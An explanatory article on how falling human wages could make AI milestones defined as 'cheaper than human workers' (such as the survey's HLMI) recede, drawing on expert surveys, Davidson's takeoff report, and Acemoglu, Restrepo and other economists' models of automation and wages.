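# Falling wages and AI milestones defined as "cheaper than human workers"

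## Milestones defined by the cost of human workers

A forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people needs a milestone, defined precisely enough that one could say on a given date whether it has been reached. Some milestones concern only what machines can do. Others add a cost clause, which requires machines to do the work more cheaply than human workers. This clause matters even though computing has been getting cheaper for decades, because wages also respond to automation. If machines take over enough work, people may have to accept lower pay, which would make them harder for machines to undercut.

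Suppose a machine can do a clerk's job for $20 an hour while the clerk earns $30. Employers start buying machines, the clerks who lose their jobs offer to work for less, and the wage falls to $18. The machine still does the job equally well for $20, but it is no longer cheaper than the clerk. A milestone defined as "cheaper than human workers" would therefore no longer be met, even though it was met when clerks earned $30. Economists' models differ on whether wages across a whole economy could fall like this, and several well-known AI forecasts depend on the answer.

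### The survey definitions

The best-known cost clause is in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace, head of the research project AI Impacts, has run four times since 2016. The first edition received answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Most of them forecast the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defines HLMI as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

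This definition of HLMI adapts one from an earlier expert survey, which required only a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The researchers deliberately made it stricter, replacing most professions with every task, and equal quality with better quality at lower cost. They were interested in social consequences, which they expected to be profound once machines did all tasks more cost-effectively than people. A machine that nobody can afford to run would have few such consequences. Because the definition covers every task, HLMI has not arrived if people remain cheaper at even one, no matter how many others machines do better and at lower cost.

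Some respondents were asked about jobs instead. Full automation of labour (FAOL) occurs when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, machines "could be built to carry out the task", again "better and more cheaply than human workers".

The questionnaire also gave respondents two instructions that the 2017 paper leaves out. It told them to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". AI Impacts (2014), a reference page last updated in 2022, includes both instructions in the HLMI definition for the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

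The feasibility instruction excludes regulation, habit, and the years a firm may take to reorganize, but it does not settle which wage to compare the machines with. Machines that nobody adopts do not affect wages, but HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last remaining task better and more cheaply than workers. By then, firms will probably have had years to adopt machines for the earlier tasks, and any effect of that adoption on wages will already have occurred.

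The wording has barely changed since. The 2022 edition repeated almost all the 2016 questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Zhang and colleagues reworded the HLMI definition for a 2019 follow-up, according to the same page, so their survey is not part of the series. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2023 wording of both milestones, including the cost clause and the feasibility instruction. The table gives the year by which each edition's combined forecast reached a 50% chance. Only some respondents answered each question.

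| Edition | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2047 figure comes from answers researchers gave in the autumn of 2023, though people still cite it as their current view. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle ends "sooner than we thought". Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the team has used almost entirely identical questions every year.

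Respondents put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI in all three editions. This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should already beat them at every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. They suggest that considering particular occupations first may have shifted people's expectations, or that some respondents thought FAOL required actual adoption, contrary to the question's wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) has the same error, describing FAOL as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. It also defines HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task, without mentioning price. Since answers differ by some seventy years between two nearly equivalent questions, it seems unlikely that respondents had worked out which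 future wage the machines were supposed to beat.

### Human-level at any cost, or at human cost

Before the first survey went out, Grace (2015) wrote in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that "human-level AI" could mean either a machine that replicates human cognitive behaviour at any cost or one that does so for the price of a human. The first could plausibly come years before the second, and should arguably be much less exciting economically. She thought people often imagine the two arriving together because they lack this distinction.

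AI Impacts illustrates the difficulty by imagining a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. Whether to call it human-level depends on the purpose. The any-cost sense is the relevant one for someone worried that an AI might acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction, or interested in how people will react to such a machine. The human-cost sense matters for machines replacing people in the labour market, for very fast economic growth, and for AI development that speeds itself up by legitimate means.

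On the same page, AI Impacts considers how long the gap between the two might last. Few AI applications at the time of writing cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests a short wait. But an early system could be both more expensive and much slower, and AI Impacts declines to estimate the delay. This reasoning assumes that the cost of human labor stays constant while the cost of the machine falls to meet it.

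### Cost clauses in current forecasts

Newer definitions have kept the cost clause in various forms. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that offers AI research and forecasting tools, charts how fifteen forecasters and groups changed their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 2023 and April 2026. It uses one definition for all of them: "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". This is looser than HLMI because it leaves out physical work and requires only "most" of the rest, but its cost clause is just as strict. FutureSearch concedes that the shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters, so the chart may well mix forecasts that require AI to be cheaper than humans with forecasts that only require it to be able to do the work.

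The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a panel survey from April and May of that year, uses a more lenient milestone. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system's inference cost, the cost of running it after training, can be up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens.

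Because of the factor of five, the $20 machine would still qualify at a wage of $18, and would stop qualifying only if equivalent labour cost less than $4 an hour. The institute's definition measures human performance as of 2025, so a later rise in professional standards cannot change the target, but it sets no year for the cost of human labour, so a later fall in pay still can.

A definition can also depend on price without using the word "cost". Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* defines AGI as AI that can "readily" perform practically all cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that the engineering and workflow changes needed to use AI for a task would be profitable, and that organisations could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. Profit depends on what the employer saves, much of which is wages. Replacing the clerk at $30 with the machine at $20 saves $10 an hour, which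 may pay for a good deal of reorganisation. If the clerk's wage falls to $18, the replacement saves nothing, and the machine can no longer "readily" do the job even though its skills have not changed.

Davidson measures progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. This fixes each task's weight, but it doesn't fix the wage that determines whether automating the task is profitable.

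### Capability milestones and entailment

A capability milestone does not depend on wages, because it is reached when machines can do the work, whatever the cost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defines its milestone as systems that, in many different fields, do at least as well as people at most "economically valuable work". Here "economically valuable" specifies which tasks count and does not limit the machine's price. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI (human-level machine intelligence) to mean AIs that are better than humans at every cognitive task. Two forecasts of HLMI can therefore differ on whether price matters.

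One milestone entails another if it cannot arrive unless the other has arrived. HLMI in the survey's sense entails the capability milestone for the same tasks, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply can do every task. The definitions alone don't establish the reverse, since the $20 machine can do the $18 clerk's work but costs more. If capability does lead to the cost-based milestone, it does so because of some fact about the economy, and forecasters need that fact before they can order their probabilities. The section "Which milestones imply which, and what that means for forecasts" covers this.

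### What sets the wage, and what sets the machine's price

The clerk's $30 is a market wage, set by how many people offer to do such work and how much of it employers want done. On the market-wage reading of a cost clause, machines have to cost less than whatever people earn at the time of the comparison. This is the natural reading of all the definitions above, none of which specifies a wage. One could instead hold the wage at its level in a stated year, as "The case for measuring cost against a fixed wage" proposes.

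Wages can fall only so far, because people can refuse to work. The lowest wage a person will accept is their reservation wage, which depends on their savings, benefits, family duties and how much they value free time. If a clerk won't work for less than $12, competition from machines can't push the clerk's wage below $12, and a machine that does the same work for $11 is cheaper than the clerk at any wage the clerk would accept.

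The reservation wage reflects opportunity cost, which is the value of a resource in its best other use. For an hour of a clerk's time, that could be the pay from another job or the value of an hour of leisure. Machine cost is the market price of the compute (processing power), energy and equipment needed to do what a person does in an hour. Because machines also have opportunity costs, that price can be far above the electricity bill. If a set of chips could earn its owner $50 an hour in drug design, the owner will not rent it out for $20 an hour to process invoices, however little the chips cost to make.

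How far these prices move depends on how much of the economy is automated. If machines take over only clerical work, clerks can become drivers or carers, and the pay in those jobs limits how far clerks' wages can fall. An economist can then use partial equilibrium analysis, which studies the market for clerks alone and holds other prices fixed, including wages elsewhere. An equilibrium is a state in which prices have settled so that buyers want as much as sellers offer. Partial equilibrium analysis does not work for a milestone that covers every task, because drivers and carers also compete with machines and their wages change too. General equilibrium analysis lets all prices adjust together, including the price of compute. It does not assume that wages fall, since cheap machines also make goods cheaper and may raise demand for whatever work is left to people.

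### From capability to cheapness

Many forecasters argue that machines will become cheaper than people because they will be able to do everything and will keep getting cheaper. When Davidson made this argument, renting an A100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $1 an hour. The chip performs roughly 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, and a standard median estimate for the human brain is 10<sup>15</sup>, so ten chips, at $10 an hour, would match a brain. Davidson expects compute prices to keep falling, so he expects that once AI can perform a task, it will do so more cheaply than a human. He therefore leaves running costs out of his measure of capability.

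He adds two caveats, both about the cost of machines. Heavy demand for AI chips could drive their price back up, and the first system able to do a valuable task may be very expensive to run. The *Takeoff speeds report* comes closer to the clerk's problem in another footnote, which notes that if automating emails moves people into coding, replacing all the coders will take more AIs than before. The footnote accounts for where displaced workers go but not for how their arrival affects coders' pay.

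The cost clause requires machine cost *c* to be lower than the wage *w*. If *w* is fixed at $30, a machine cost that keeps falling towards zero must eventually drop below it. But if *w* can change, falling machine cost doesn't guarantee that the clause will be met. For example, if machine cost halves from $20 to $10 while the wage drops from $30 to $9, machines go from being cheaper than workers to being more expensive. Inferring the cost-based milestone from capability therefore requires a further premise about wages, either that they fall more slowly than machine cost or that they stop falling at a level machine cost can get below.

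## The case that lower wages hold automation back

The clerk's wage drop from $30 to $18 was an assumption. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) presents a model that explains why pay would fall and how employers would respond. In the model, employers may leave a task to people even though machines can do it, and each wave of automation makes the next one less profitable.

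### The ability limit and the cost limit

The economy in the model makes one final product by combining many tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo order the tasks by people's advantage over machines, γ(*i*), which is the number of machine-hours needed to match one hour of a person's work on task *i*. Where γ is 2, a machine needs two hours to do what a person does in one. They assume that γ rises steadily from the first task to the last. People can do every task, but machines can do only those up to a point *I*, called the ability limit here.

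Ability alone doesn't decide who does the work. An employer pays a wage *W* for an hour of a person's time and a rent *R* for an hour of a machine's. A machine-hour's worth of work therefore costs *W*/γ(*i*) from a person and *R* from a machine, and the employer picks the cheaper. Somewhere along the line the two cost the same. That point, *Ĩ*, is the cost limit, and it satisfies

*W*/*R* = γ(*Ĩ*).

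The left side is the number of machine-hours that an hour's wage would buy, and the right side is the number needed to replace an hour of a person's work at the borderline task. Machines are cheaper than people for tasks below that one and more expensive for tasks above it. Replacing an hour of a person's work at task *i* with machines costs *R* × γ(*i*), so the cost clause holds wherever this is less than *W*.

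Machines end up with a task only if they are both able to do it and no dearer than people. The range they actually take over is therefore the smaller of the two limits:

actual automation = min(*I*, *Ĩ*).

Employers put each new ability to use at once if the ability limit is smaller than the cost limit. If the cost limit is smaller, a new ability leaves output, wages and machine rents unchanged. The added tasks lie above *Ĩ*, where employers already prefer people at the going wage, so they buy no machines for those tasks and no one loses a job. Under these conditions, AI could reach a capability milestone without any effect on economic statistics.

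### Six tasks and a falling wage

Suppose there are six tasks and a machine rents for $20 an hour. For each task, the table shows what it costs to have a person do the work the machine does in an hour, at two different wages.

| Task | γ | Person's price at a $30 wage | Person's price at a $21 wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | $60.00 | $42.00 |
| B | 0.75 | $40.00 | $28.00 |
| C | 1 | $30.00 | $21.00 |
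| D | 1.2 | $25.00 | $17.50 |
| E | 1.4 | $21.43 | $15.00 |
| F | 2 | $15.00 | $10.50 |

At first, machines can do only tasks A and B, and people earn $30. At that wage, machines would also be cheaper than people at C, D and E if they could do them. Machines then become able to do all six tasks. A forecaster who applied the cost clause that same day would find that machines met it on five of the six.

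Employers now start buying machines for C, D and E. The people who did that work crowd into F, and the wage drops. As it drops, people become the cheaper choice again at E and then at D. Once the wage reaches $21, machines are cheaper only at A, B and C, employers keep people for the rest, and the wage can settle. Machines have gone from being able to do two tasks to being able to do six, but employers have automated just one more. The set of tasks at which machines are cheaper has shrunk from five to three. (In the full model the machine rent rises as well, because employers want more machines, and this tips the balance further towards people.)

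The wage could not settle at $18 here. Employers would want people to do task C again at that wage, so people would be doing the same four tasks as when they earned $30, with no reason for their pay to be lower. In this model, then, falling wages stall automation but don't reverse it. But they can reduce the number of tasks that machines could do more cheaply than people at the current wage, whether or not employers have adopted the machines. The survey's instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" directs respondents to that number, which can peak before employers have had time to act on it.

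### When automation lowers pay

Whether the wage falls at all depends on two opposing effects. Cheaper production raises output, and with it the demand for people in the tasks they still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. The displacement effect works the other way, because the same number of people must now fit into fewer tasks, and each additional person there adds less. With the stock of machines fixed, the change in the wage is

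d ln *W* = d ln *Y* − (1 − *s*) × Λ/(σ + ε) × d*I*.

Here d ln *Y* is the proportional gain in output from automating a few more tasks, d*I*, with the same people and machines. Labour's share of income is *s*, and Λ measures how far the change shifts the balance of tasks from people to machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the economy swaps machines for people as their relative price changes, and ε measures how strongly labour supply responds to pay. If many people stop working when pay drops, ε is large and the wage falls less.

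The productivity effect depends on how much an employer saves by switching to machines. Near the cost limit, a machine is only slightly cheaper than a person, so the employer saves almost nothing, but the displacement effect is no weaker. Pay therefore falls as automation nears the cost limit, where a small drop is enough to make people the cheaper choice. Machines that are far cheaper than people may raise wages from the start.

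*Too fast to adjust* (2026) models the sector that takes in displaced workers and finds that a faster inflow lowers pay there. How much pay falls depends on how easily the sector absorbs them. If enough of them later leave the workforce, pay can end up higher than after a slower inflow.

Over a longer period, wages recover. Automation raises machine rents, which attracts investment, and the stock of machines grows until rents fall back to the level savers require. The productivity gains then go to workers, whose wage ends up above its old path, or roughly on it if the machines saved very little. This is a problem for a case built on lower wages, but wages can still hold automation back by rising too slowly. As machines become able to do harder tasks, the wage rises by less than people's advantage over machines at the next hardest task. The range of tasks machines can do therefore grows faster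 than the range they can do more cheaply than people, and eventually exceeds it. People then keep the remaining tasks because their pay has lagged behind their advantage at those tasks, even though they earn more than they used to.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, this can last if *B*, the output of one unit of capital in an economy where machines do everything, is less than the rent that savers require in the long run. That rent is ρ + δ + θ*g*, where ρ is savers' impatience, δ is the rate at which machines wear out, *g* is the growth rate, and θ measures how much savers dislike uneven consumption over time. Under this condition, machines can be able to do every task without meeting the cost-based milestone, while people go on doing a constant share of the tasks.

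If *B* is greater, the model allows a path on which machines do all the work and labour's share of income is zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo liken this to the fate of horses, a comparison they take from the economist Wassily Leontief. Much of the disagreement over whether capable AI will be cheaper than human workers is about whether *B* is this high, and AI good enough to run an economy alone might well raise *B* a lot.

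### When cheap labour slows invention

In the full version of the model, advances in automation are no longer taken as given. Scientists choose between automating existing tasks and inventing new ones that people do better. An automation technology is worth more to its inventor the more wages exceed the cost of renting machines. After a burst of automation, labour is cheap in the tasks that would be automated next, so scientists shift towards creating new tasks. Under the model's main assumptions, the economy returns to a path on which automation and new tasks advance at the same rate. If automation becomes permanently easier to invent, the economy settles on a path with less employment and a smaller labour share, but people still have work.

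On these paths, employers use every automation technology as soon as it exists, because nobody invents machines that would not sell. Lower wages then delay a cost-based milestone by slowing the growth of capability, so they delay the capability milestone too. This account fits a machine designed for one job, such as a welding robot, better than it fits general-purpose AI. A system trained for well-paid work may also become able to do badly paid work as a by-product. It could then be capable of jobs that it can't do more cheaply than people, even if nobody would have paid to develop those abilities.

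The self-correction also depends on a rule about patents. In the main model, an inventor who automates a task must compensate the owner of the technology it replaces, so the inventor gains only from the difference in cost between machine and person. Acemoglu and Restrepo also try a version without compensation, in which the inventor keeps all the revenue and has no reason to consider how little the displaced workers were paid. In that version, unless automation gets harder as it approaches the newest tasks, the economy has no stable path on which people and machines share the work, and it moves to either full automation or none.

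*Capital and Wages* (Acemoglu 2024) shows that low pay and rapid automation can also go together. If technology stays the same, more capital always raises wages. But plentiful capital gives inventors reason to develop technologies that use more of it, and low wages don't stop them. In the paper's simplest example, the wage equals one minus the degree of automation, so extra capital leads to more automation and a lower wage. The result extends to any economy in which machines substitute for people easily enough.

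### Falling wages among competing firms

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask whether falling wages would keep firms from automating more than is good for them collectively. In their model, a firm pays *w* for a person to do a task or *c* for AI to do it, so each automated task saves *w* − *c*, less an integration cost that grows with each additional task. Laid-off workers also spend less. If they replace a share η of their lost income, and workers spend a share λ of what they earn on the industry's products, each automated task costs the industry λ(1 − η)*w* in sales. The firm that automated the task bears only part of that loss, and its competitors bear the rest.

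Automation therefore pays for a single firm once the number of firms in the industry exceeds

λ(1 − η)*w* / (*w* − *c*).

With the paper's illustrative values of λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3, and AI costing $20, the threshold at a wage of $30 is 1.05, so two competitors are enough for automation to start. At a wage of $21 the threshold is 7.35, so it takes eight. A modest fall in pay has such a large effect because the saving from automation shrinks much faster than the lost sales do.

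Their basic model holds the wage fixed, while an extension lets it fall as automation spreads. Proposition 9 shows that the threshold then rises, but wherever firms do automate, they still automate more than would maximise their joint profits. Suppose there are very many firms and the wage would fall evenly from $30 with no automation to $22 with full automation. Suppose also that integration costs rise evenly from zero for the first task to $12 for the last. At a fixed wage of $30, each firm would automate 83% of its tasks. With the falling wage, each firm stops at 50%, where the wage is $26. Each automated task then saves its firm $6 before integration costs and reduces the industry's sales by $9.10.

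The excess automation disappears only as the wage approaches the cost of the AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a "Pyrrhic resolution", since the people still employed would earn little more than the machines cost. Even then, some excess may remain if AI produces more per task than a person does. Each firm then expects to take sales from its rivals by automating, so it has a reason to keep automating even when it saves little on wages.

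The extension's most important assumption for milestones is that the wage stays above *c* at every level of automation. People in this model therefore never undercut the machines, so machines always meet the cost clause at the tasks they can do. The paper supports the claim that falling wages slow automation, but it can't show that people would become the cheaper option, because it assumes they won't.

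*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about firms that choose between replacing workers and equipping them with AI. As more firms replace workers, wages fall, which makes it cheaper to keep people on. But the market also shrinks, which gives firms less reason to keep them. If the effect of the shrinking market outweighs the effect of lower wages, firms automate because other firms do.

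### What can overcome the brake

The most obvious problem with the argument is that machine costs may fall faster than wages. If the machine rent in the six-task example halves to $10 while people go on earning $21, even F costs $10.50 when a person does it, and machines are cheaper at every task. To keep F, people would have to work for less than $20 an hour. At a machine rent of $1, they would have to work for less than $2, so whether they kept F would also depend on the lowest wage they would accept.

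In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, wages do not necessarily fall as machines get cheaper. Wages fall when machines take over more tasks, but rise when machines become more plentiful or better at tasks they already do. In the second case, people become more expensive while machines become cheaper, and both changes widen the range of tasks that machines can do more cheaply than people.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a transition during which the wage of replaceable workers exactly equals the price of AI that does the same work. A milestone that requires AI to do the work "more cheaply" would not be met during that period if human cost is read as the market wage. If the transition ends, however, AI becomes the cheaper input, and all the replaceable workers move into building AI. The level at which wages settle in the long run is a separate dispute.

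New tasks can also raise wages again. The United States added about 50 million jobs between 1980 and 2015, and Acemoglu and Restrepo associate about 60% of them with the faster growth of occupations that had new job titles. Suppose a new task G, with a γ of 3, replaces A in the example. If the wage recovers to $26, machines become cheaper at D, and people keep E, F and G. A milestone that covers every task is no closer, because G is now at the top of the list. A forecaster has to decide whether "every task" means the tasks people do today or those they will be doing when the milestone is reached.

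And wages may not fall. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI lowers pay only if employers can substitute it for labour more easily than existing estimates suggest. Those estimates may be a poor guide to HLMI, since they come from economies in which machines could do only part of the work. But Trammell and Korinek conclude in a review that wages could rise or fall even under full automation, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change. If wages rise, the cost clause becomes easier to meet.

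### Who applies the argument to milestones

No economist seems to have argued in print that an AI milestone such as HLMI could recede as wages fall. The claim is an inference from the models of Acemoglu and Restrepo, who were explaining employment and the labour share, and of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, who were arguing for a tax on automation.

Some economists avoid the problem by using a capability milestone. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) defines AGI as the ability to do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He then treats AGI as a perfect substitute for labour and works out its effect on growth.

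Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, comes closer in a 2025 post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. He defines full automation as AI and robotics that can produce everything people like to consume, from inputs that "currently cost less than what humans currently earn" for the same work. He then asks what would happen to wages, but not whether a change in wages could affect the milestone. Under his definition it could not, because "currently" fixes both the cost of the inputs and human earnings at today's prices. If people later accepted lower pay, full automation would be no harder to reach.

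## The case that wages settle at the cost of replacing a worker with compute

In the models so far, people keep some tasks because machines are too few or too expensive to take them all. In the chapter *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), one of the two economists behind the task model above, studies an economy in which computing power grows without limit. He finds that people end up earning roughly what it would cost to do their work with compute, and in some jobs less. Machines are then cheaper than people at many tasks, but at the others they cost the same or more, so they never become cheaper at everything.

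### Work that people or compute can do

Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. For each kind, ω, the amount that gets done is

*X*(ω) = *L*(ω) + *Q*(ω)/α(ω).

*L*(ω) is the hours people put in, *Q*(ω) is the compute assigned to the work, and α(ω) is the compute needed to replace one hour of a person's time. If α is 10, ten units of compute add as much as one more hour from a person. The plus sign is a strong assumption, because it makes people and compute fully interchangeable at the rate α.

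α is infinite for any task at which no amount of compute can replace a person. Restrepo defines AGI as the point at which α is finite for all work. This is a capability milestone, and he stresses that doing all work with compute may be feasible without being practical. His other premise is that compute is finite at any moment but keeps growing. He cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second today and might one day reach 10<sup>54</sup>, compared with 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> for a human brain.

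For physical work, a unit of compute also includes the energy that the machines need. For work that seems to need a human touch, Restrepo assumes that enough compute can compensate for the lack of one. He imagines an AI therapist that never tires, knows the patient perfectly and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. In *Discussion*, a reply to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give the counterexample of athletes, whose human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. This objection is weaker against HLMI, because the survey's instructions exclude such advantages.

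### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of an extra hour of it, also grows without limit. His suggested examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, logistics and science. He calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges as examples, and thinks academic economics may be another.

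In the long run, machines do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose compute produces the energy while only people handle logistics. Energy output grows with the stock of compute, but logistics can't grow beyond what the available people can manage, so an extra hour of logistics work becomes increasingly valuable. Eventually that hour is worth more than the compute that could replace it, and owners of compute start offering logistics too. People may continue to work in logistics alongside the machines. In supplementary work, the value of an extra hour may never rise that high, in which case people continue to do all of it.

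### The compute cost as a ceiling and a floor

Most people can do several kinds of work. In bottleneck work, they add most to output by choosing the kind with the highest α they can manage, because that saves the most compute. Restrepo calls the compute requirement of this task the worker's compute-equivalent units, or CEU. If a unit of compute costs *A*, the wage is

*W* = *A* × CEU.

The right-hand side is the worker's compute-equivalent cost, the value of the compute needed to replicate their most compute-hungry task.

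The formula comes from adding people and compute together. An hour of work at a task frees α units of compute, so a person who does the most demanding task they can adds CEU units to the economy's total. If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + Σ CEU(*s*) × *H*(*s*)),

where *Q* is the stock of compute and *H*(*s*) is the number of people with skill *s*. One more person adds *A* × CEU to output, and competition among employers makes that the wage.

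*A* is also what one more unit of compute adds to output. This amount does not shrink towards zero as compute grows, because Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as much of every kind of work gives twice the output. Once compute can expand every bottleneck, no shortage elsewhere makes extra compute less useful. The price of compute, measured in goods, therefore stops falling at *A*. Wages settle at *A* × CEU while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero even though wages do not.

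When people and machines do the same task, the cost of replacing a worker with compute sets both a ceiling and a floor on the wage. If people cost more than the compute, employers buy compute instead. If people cost less, employers who rent compute for the task can save money by hiring people, and they bid the wage up until the saving disappears. The floor therefore exists only while employers are using compute that people could replace.

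Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, derives the same limits from a firm's choice between people and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). An hour of an agent's work needs *k* units of compute at a rent of *r*, and λ agent-hours match one hour of a person's work, so replacing that hour costs λ*kr* in compute. Zhu concludes that the market for compute now sets the price of such work, since doubling *r* doubles the most a person can charge.

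In supplementary work that machines leave alone, wages can fall below the cost of replacing a worker with compute but can't rise above it. Restrepo explains that so many people already do this work that their pay is too low for compute to be worth using. People are strictly cheaper than machines there, so the work doesn't meet a milestone's requirement that machines be cheaper than human workers. What these workers could earn elsewhere still gives them some protection. A potter who could also process invoices, a job done by both people and machines, need not accept less than invoice processing pays.

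### Three tasks and a tie

Imagine clerks who can process invoices, answer customers or settle disputes, all of which are bottleneck work. Replacing an hour of a clerk's time takes 4 units of compute for invoices, 6 for customers and 10 for disputes.

| Task | Compute needed | Machine cost at $2 a unit | Machine cost at $1 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 4 | $8 | $4 |
| Customers | 6 | $12 | $6 |
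| Disputes | 10 | $20 | $10 |
| *Clerk's wage* | | *$20* | *$10* |

With compute at $2 a unit, nobody will pay a clerk more than $8 an hour to process invoices or $12 to answer customers, so the clerks move to resolving disputes. There are more disputes than they can handle, so machines handle some too, and the wage settles at $20, the cost of the compute needed to replace an hour of a clerk's work on disputes. If clerks were available at $19, employers would hire them instead of using machines, and if clerks cost $21, employers would use machines instead.

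When the price of compute halves, the machine cost of settling disputes drops to $10, and the wage falls with it. Both before and after the change, machines are strictly cheaper than clerks for invoices and customers but cost the same for disputes. HLMI requires machines to be cheaper at every task, so it is never reached, however cheap compute becomes.

Dividing the wage by the machine cost of a task gives

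*W* / (*A* × α) = CEU / α.

The price of compute cancels out of the ratio, so cheaper compute cannot change its values of 2.5 for invoices, about 1.7 for customers and exactly 1 for disputes. Better software can lower α, but it also lowers CEU whenever it improves the most demanding task. This undercuts Davidson's argument that falling compute prices will make capable AI cheaper than people.

A definition that requires machines to be no more expensive than people would count equal costs as success, and so would the Forecasting Research Institute's, which lets the system cost up to five times as much as human labour. In practice, nobody could measure an exact tie. Machines would be a few cents cheaper in some offices and a few cents more expensive in others, and a forecaster might well declare the milestone met. Supplementary work is the bigger obstacle to HLMI, because people can be much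 cheaper than machines at it.

The tie also depends on people and compute being interchangeable. Zhu gives a version in which they are only partial substitutes, so the value of a person's hour depends on how scarce people are relative to agents. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, the two kinds of labour have equal weights, and agents supply a hundred hours for every human hour, the formula puts the wage at ten times the compute cost of an agent-hour. Machines would then be far cheaper than people, and would stay cheaper. But employers would be paying ten times as much for a person because more machine-hours are a poor replacement. That makes it doubtful that the machines do the work better, which HLMI also requires.

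### Compute-binding and algorithm-binding transitions

In this argument, wages eventually equal the cost of replacing a worker with compute. Before then, machines may for a time be strictly cheaper than people at everything a given worker can do. Whether that happens depends on whether the software or the compute to run it arrives last.

Restrepo calls a transition compute-binding when software that can do the work already exists but compute is too scarce to be worth using on it. Employers automate each worker's tasks in order of the compute required, starting with those that need the least. If clerks earn $30 an hour, compute costs $10 a unit, and an hour of invoicing takes four units, automating that hour costs $40, so employers leave invoicing to the clerks. Once the price of compute falls to $7.50, machine and clerk both cost $30, and employers begin to switch. The clerks' pay then falls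 in step with the price of compute until the last of them has left invoicing. After that, their pay rises again because economic growth increases demand for the work they still do.

The same thing happens with customers, and finally with disputes. Machines start on disputes only when ten units of compute cost as much as a clerk, and from then on the wage equals the cost of that compute. Machines cost more than clerks at each task until the two costs are equal, so they are never strictly cheaper at a task that clerks are still doing. The cost clause is therefore never met for the clerks.

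An algorithm-binding transition reverses the order. Compute is plentiful, and employers automate a task as soon as somebody works out how. Suppose compute costs $2 a unit and machines can handle invoices and customers but not disputes. Clerks may earn $35 for settling disputes, since nobody else can. Then a developer releases software that settles them for $20. Machines are now strictly cheaper than clerks at all three tasks, but the wage soon drops to $20, and machines are no longer cheaper at disputes.

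In Restrepo's equations, the wage drops at once, so a forecaster would have no time to observe the gap. In an actual labour market, contracts and habit could keep the gap open for months or years. But HLMI covers every task in the economy, so the gaps would have to be open in all occupations at the same time. If machines overtook paralegals in one year and surgeons five years later, the paralegals' wage would probably have fallen to match the machines' cost before the surgeons' gap opened. The gaps could all be open together if one general system became capable of nearly everything within a few months, but this would be unlikely if automation spread through occupations over decades.

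The price of compute falls steadily when compute is the bottleneck, but it can jump when algorithms are, because each new ability gives compute another valuable use. A jump raises the pay of workers whose wages have already reached the cost of replacing them with compute, and the machines they compete with become more expensive by the same proportion.

Restrepo presents the two transitions as extremes, while Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with some tasks limited by software and others by compute. They think the compute-bound part could last a long time. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper at many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

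### Higher wages and the same tie

Pay doesn't have to fall for people to stay competitive with machines. In Proposition 6, Restrepo compares an economy without compute to the same economy as it acquires AGI, and finds that total wages never fall below their starting level.

The proof uses a thought experiment in which a small, representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces exactly what it would have produced in the old economy. With constant returns, a small group can do this as productively as the whole workforce did. A competitive economy already puts resources where they add most to output, so the move cannot raise total output. The group must therefore add at least as much by staying as it could make in the zone. Since workers earn what they add, their combined wages are at least as high as before.

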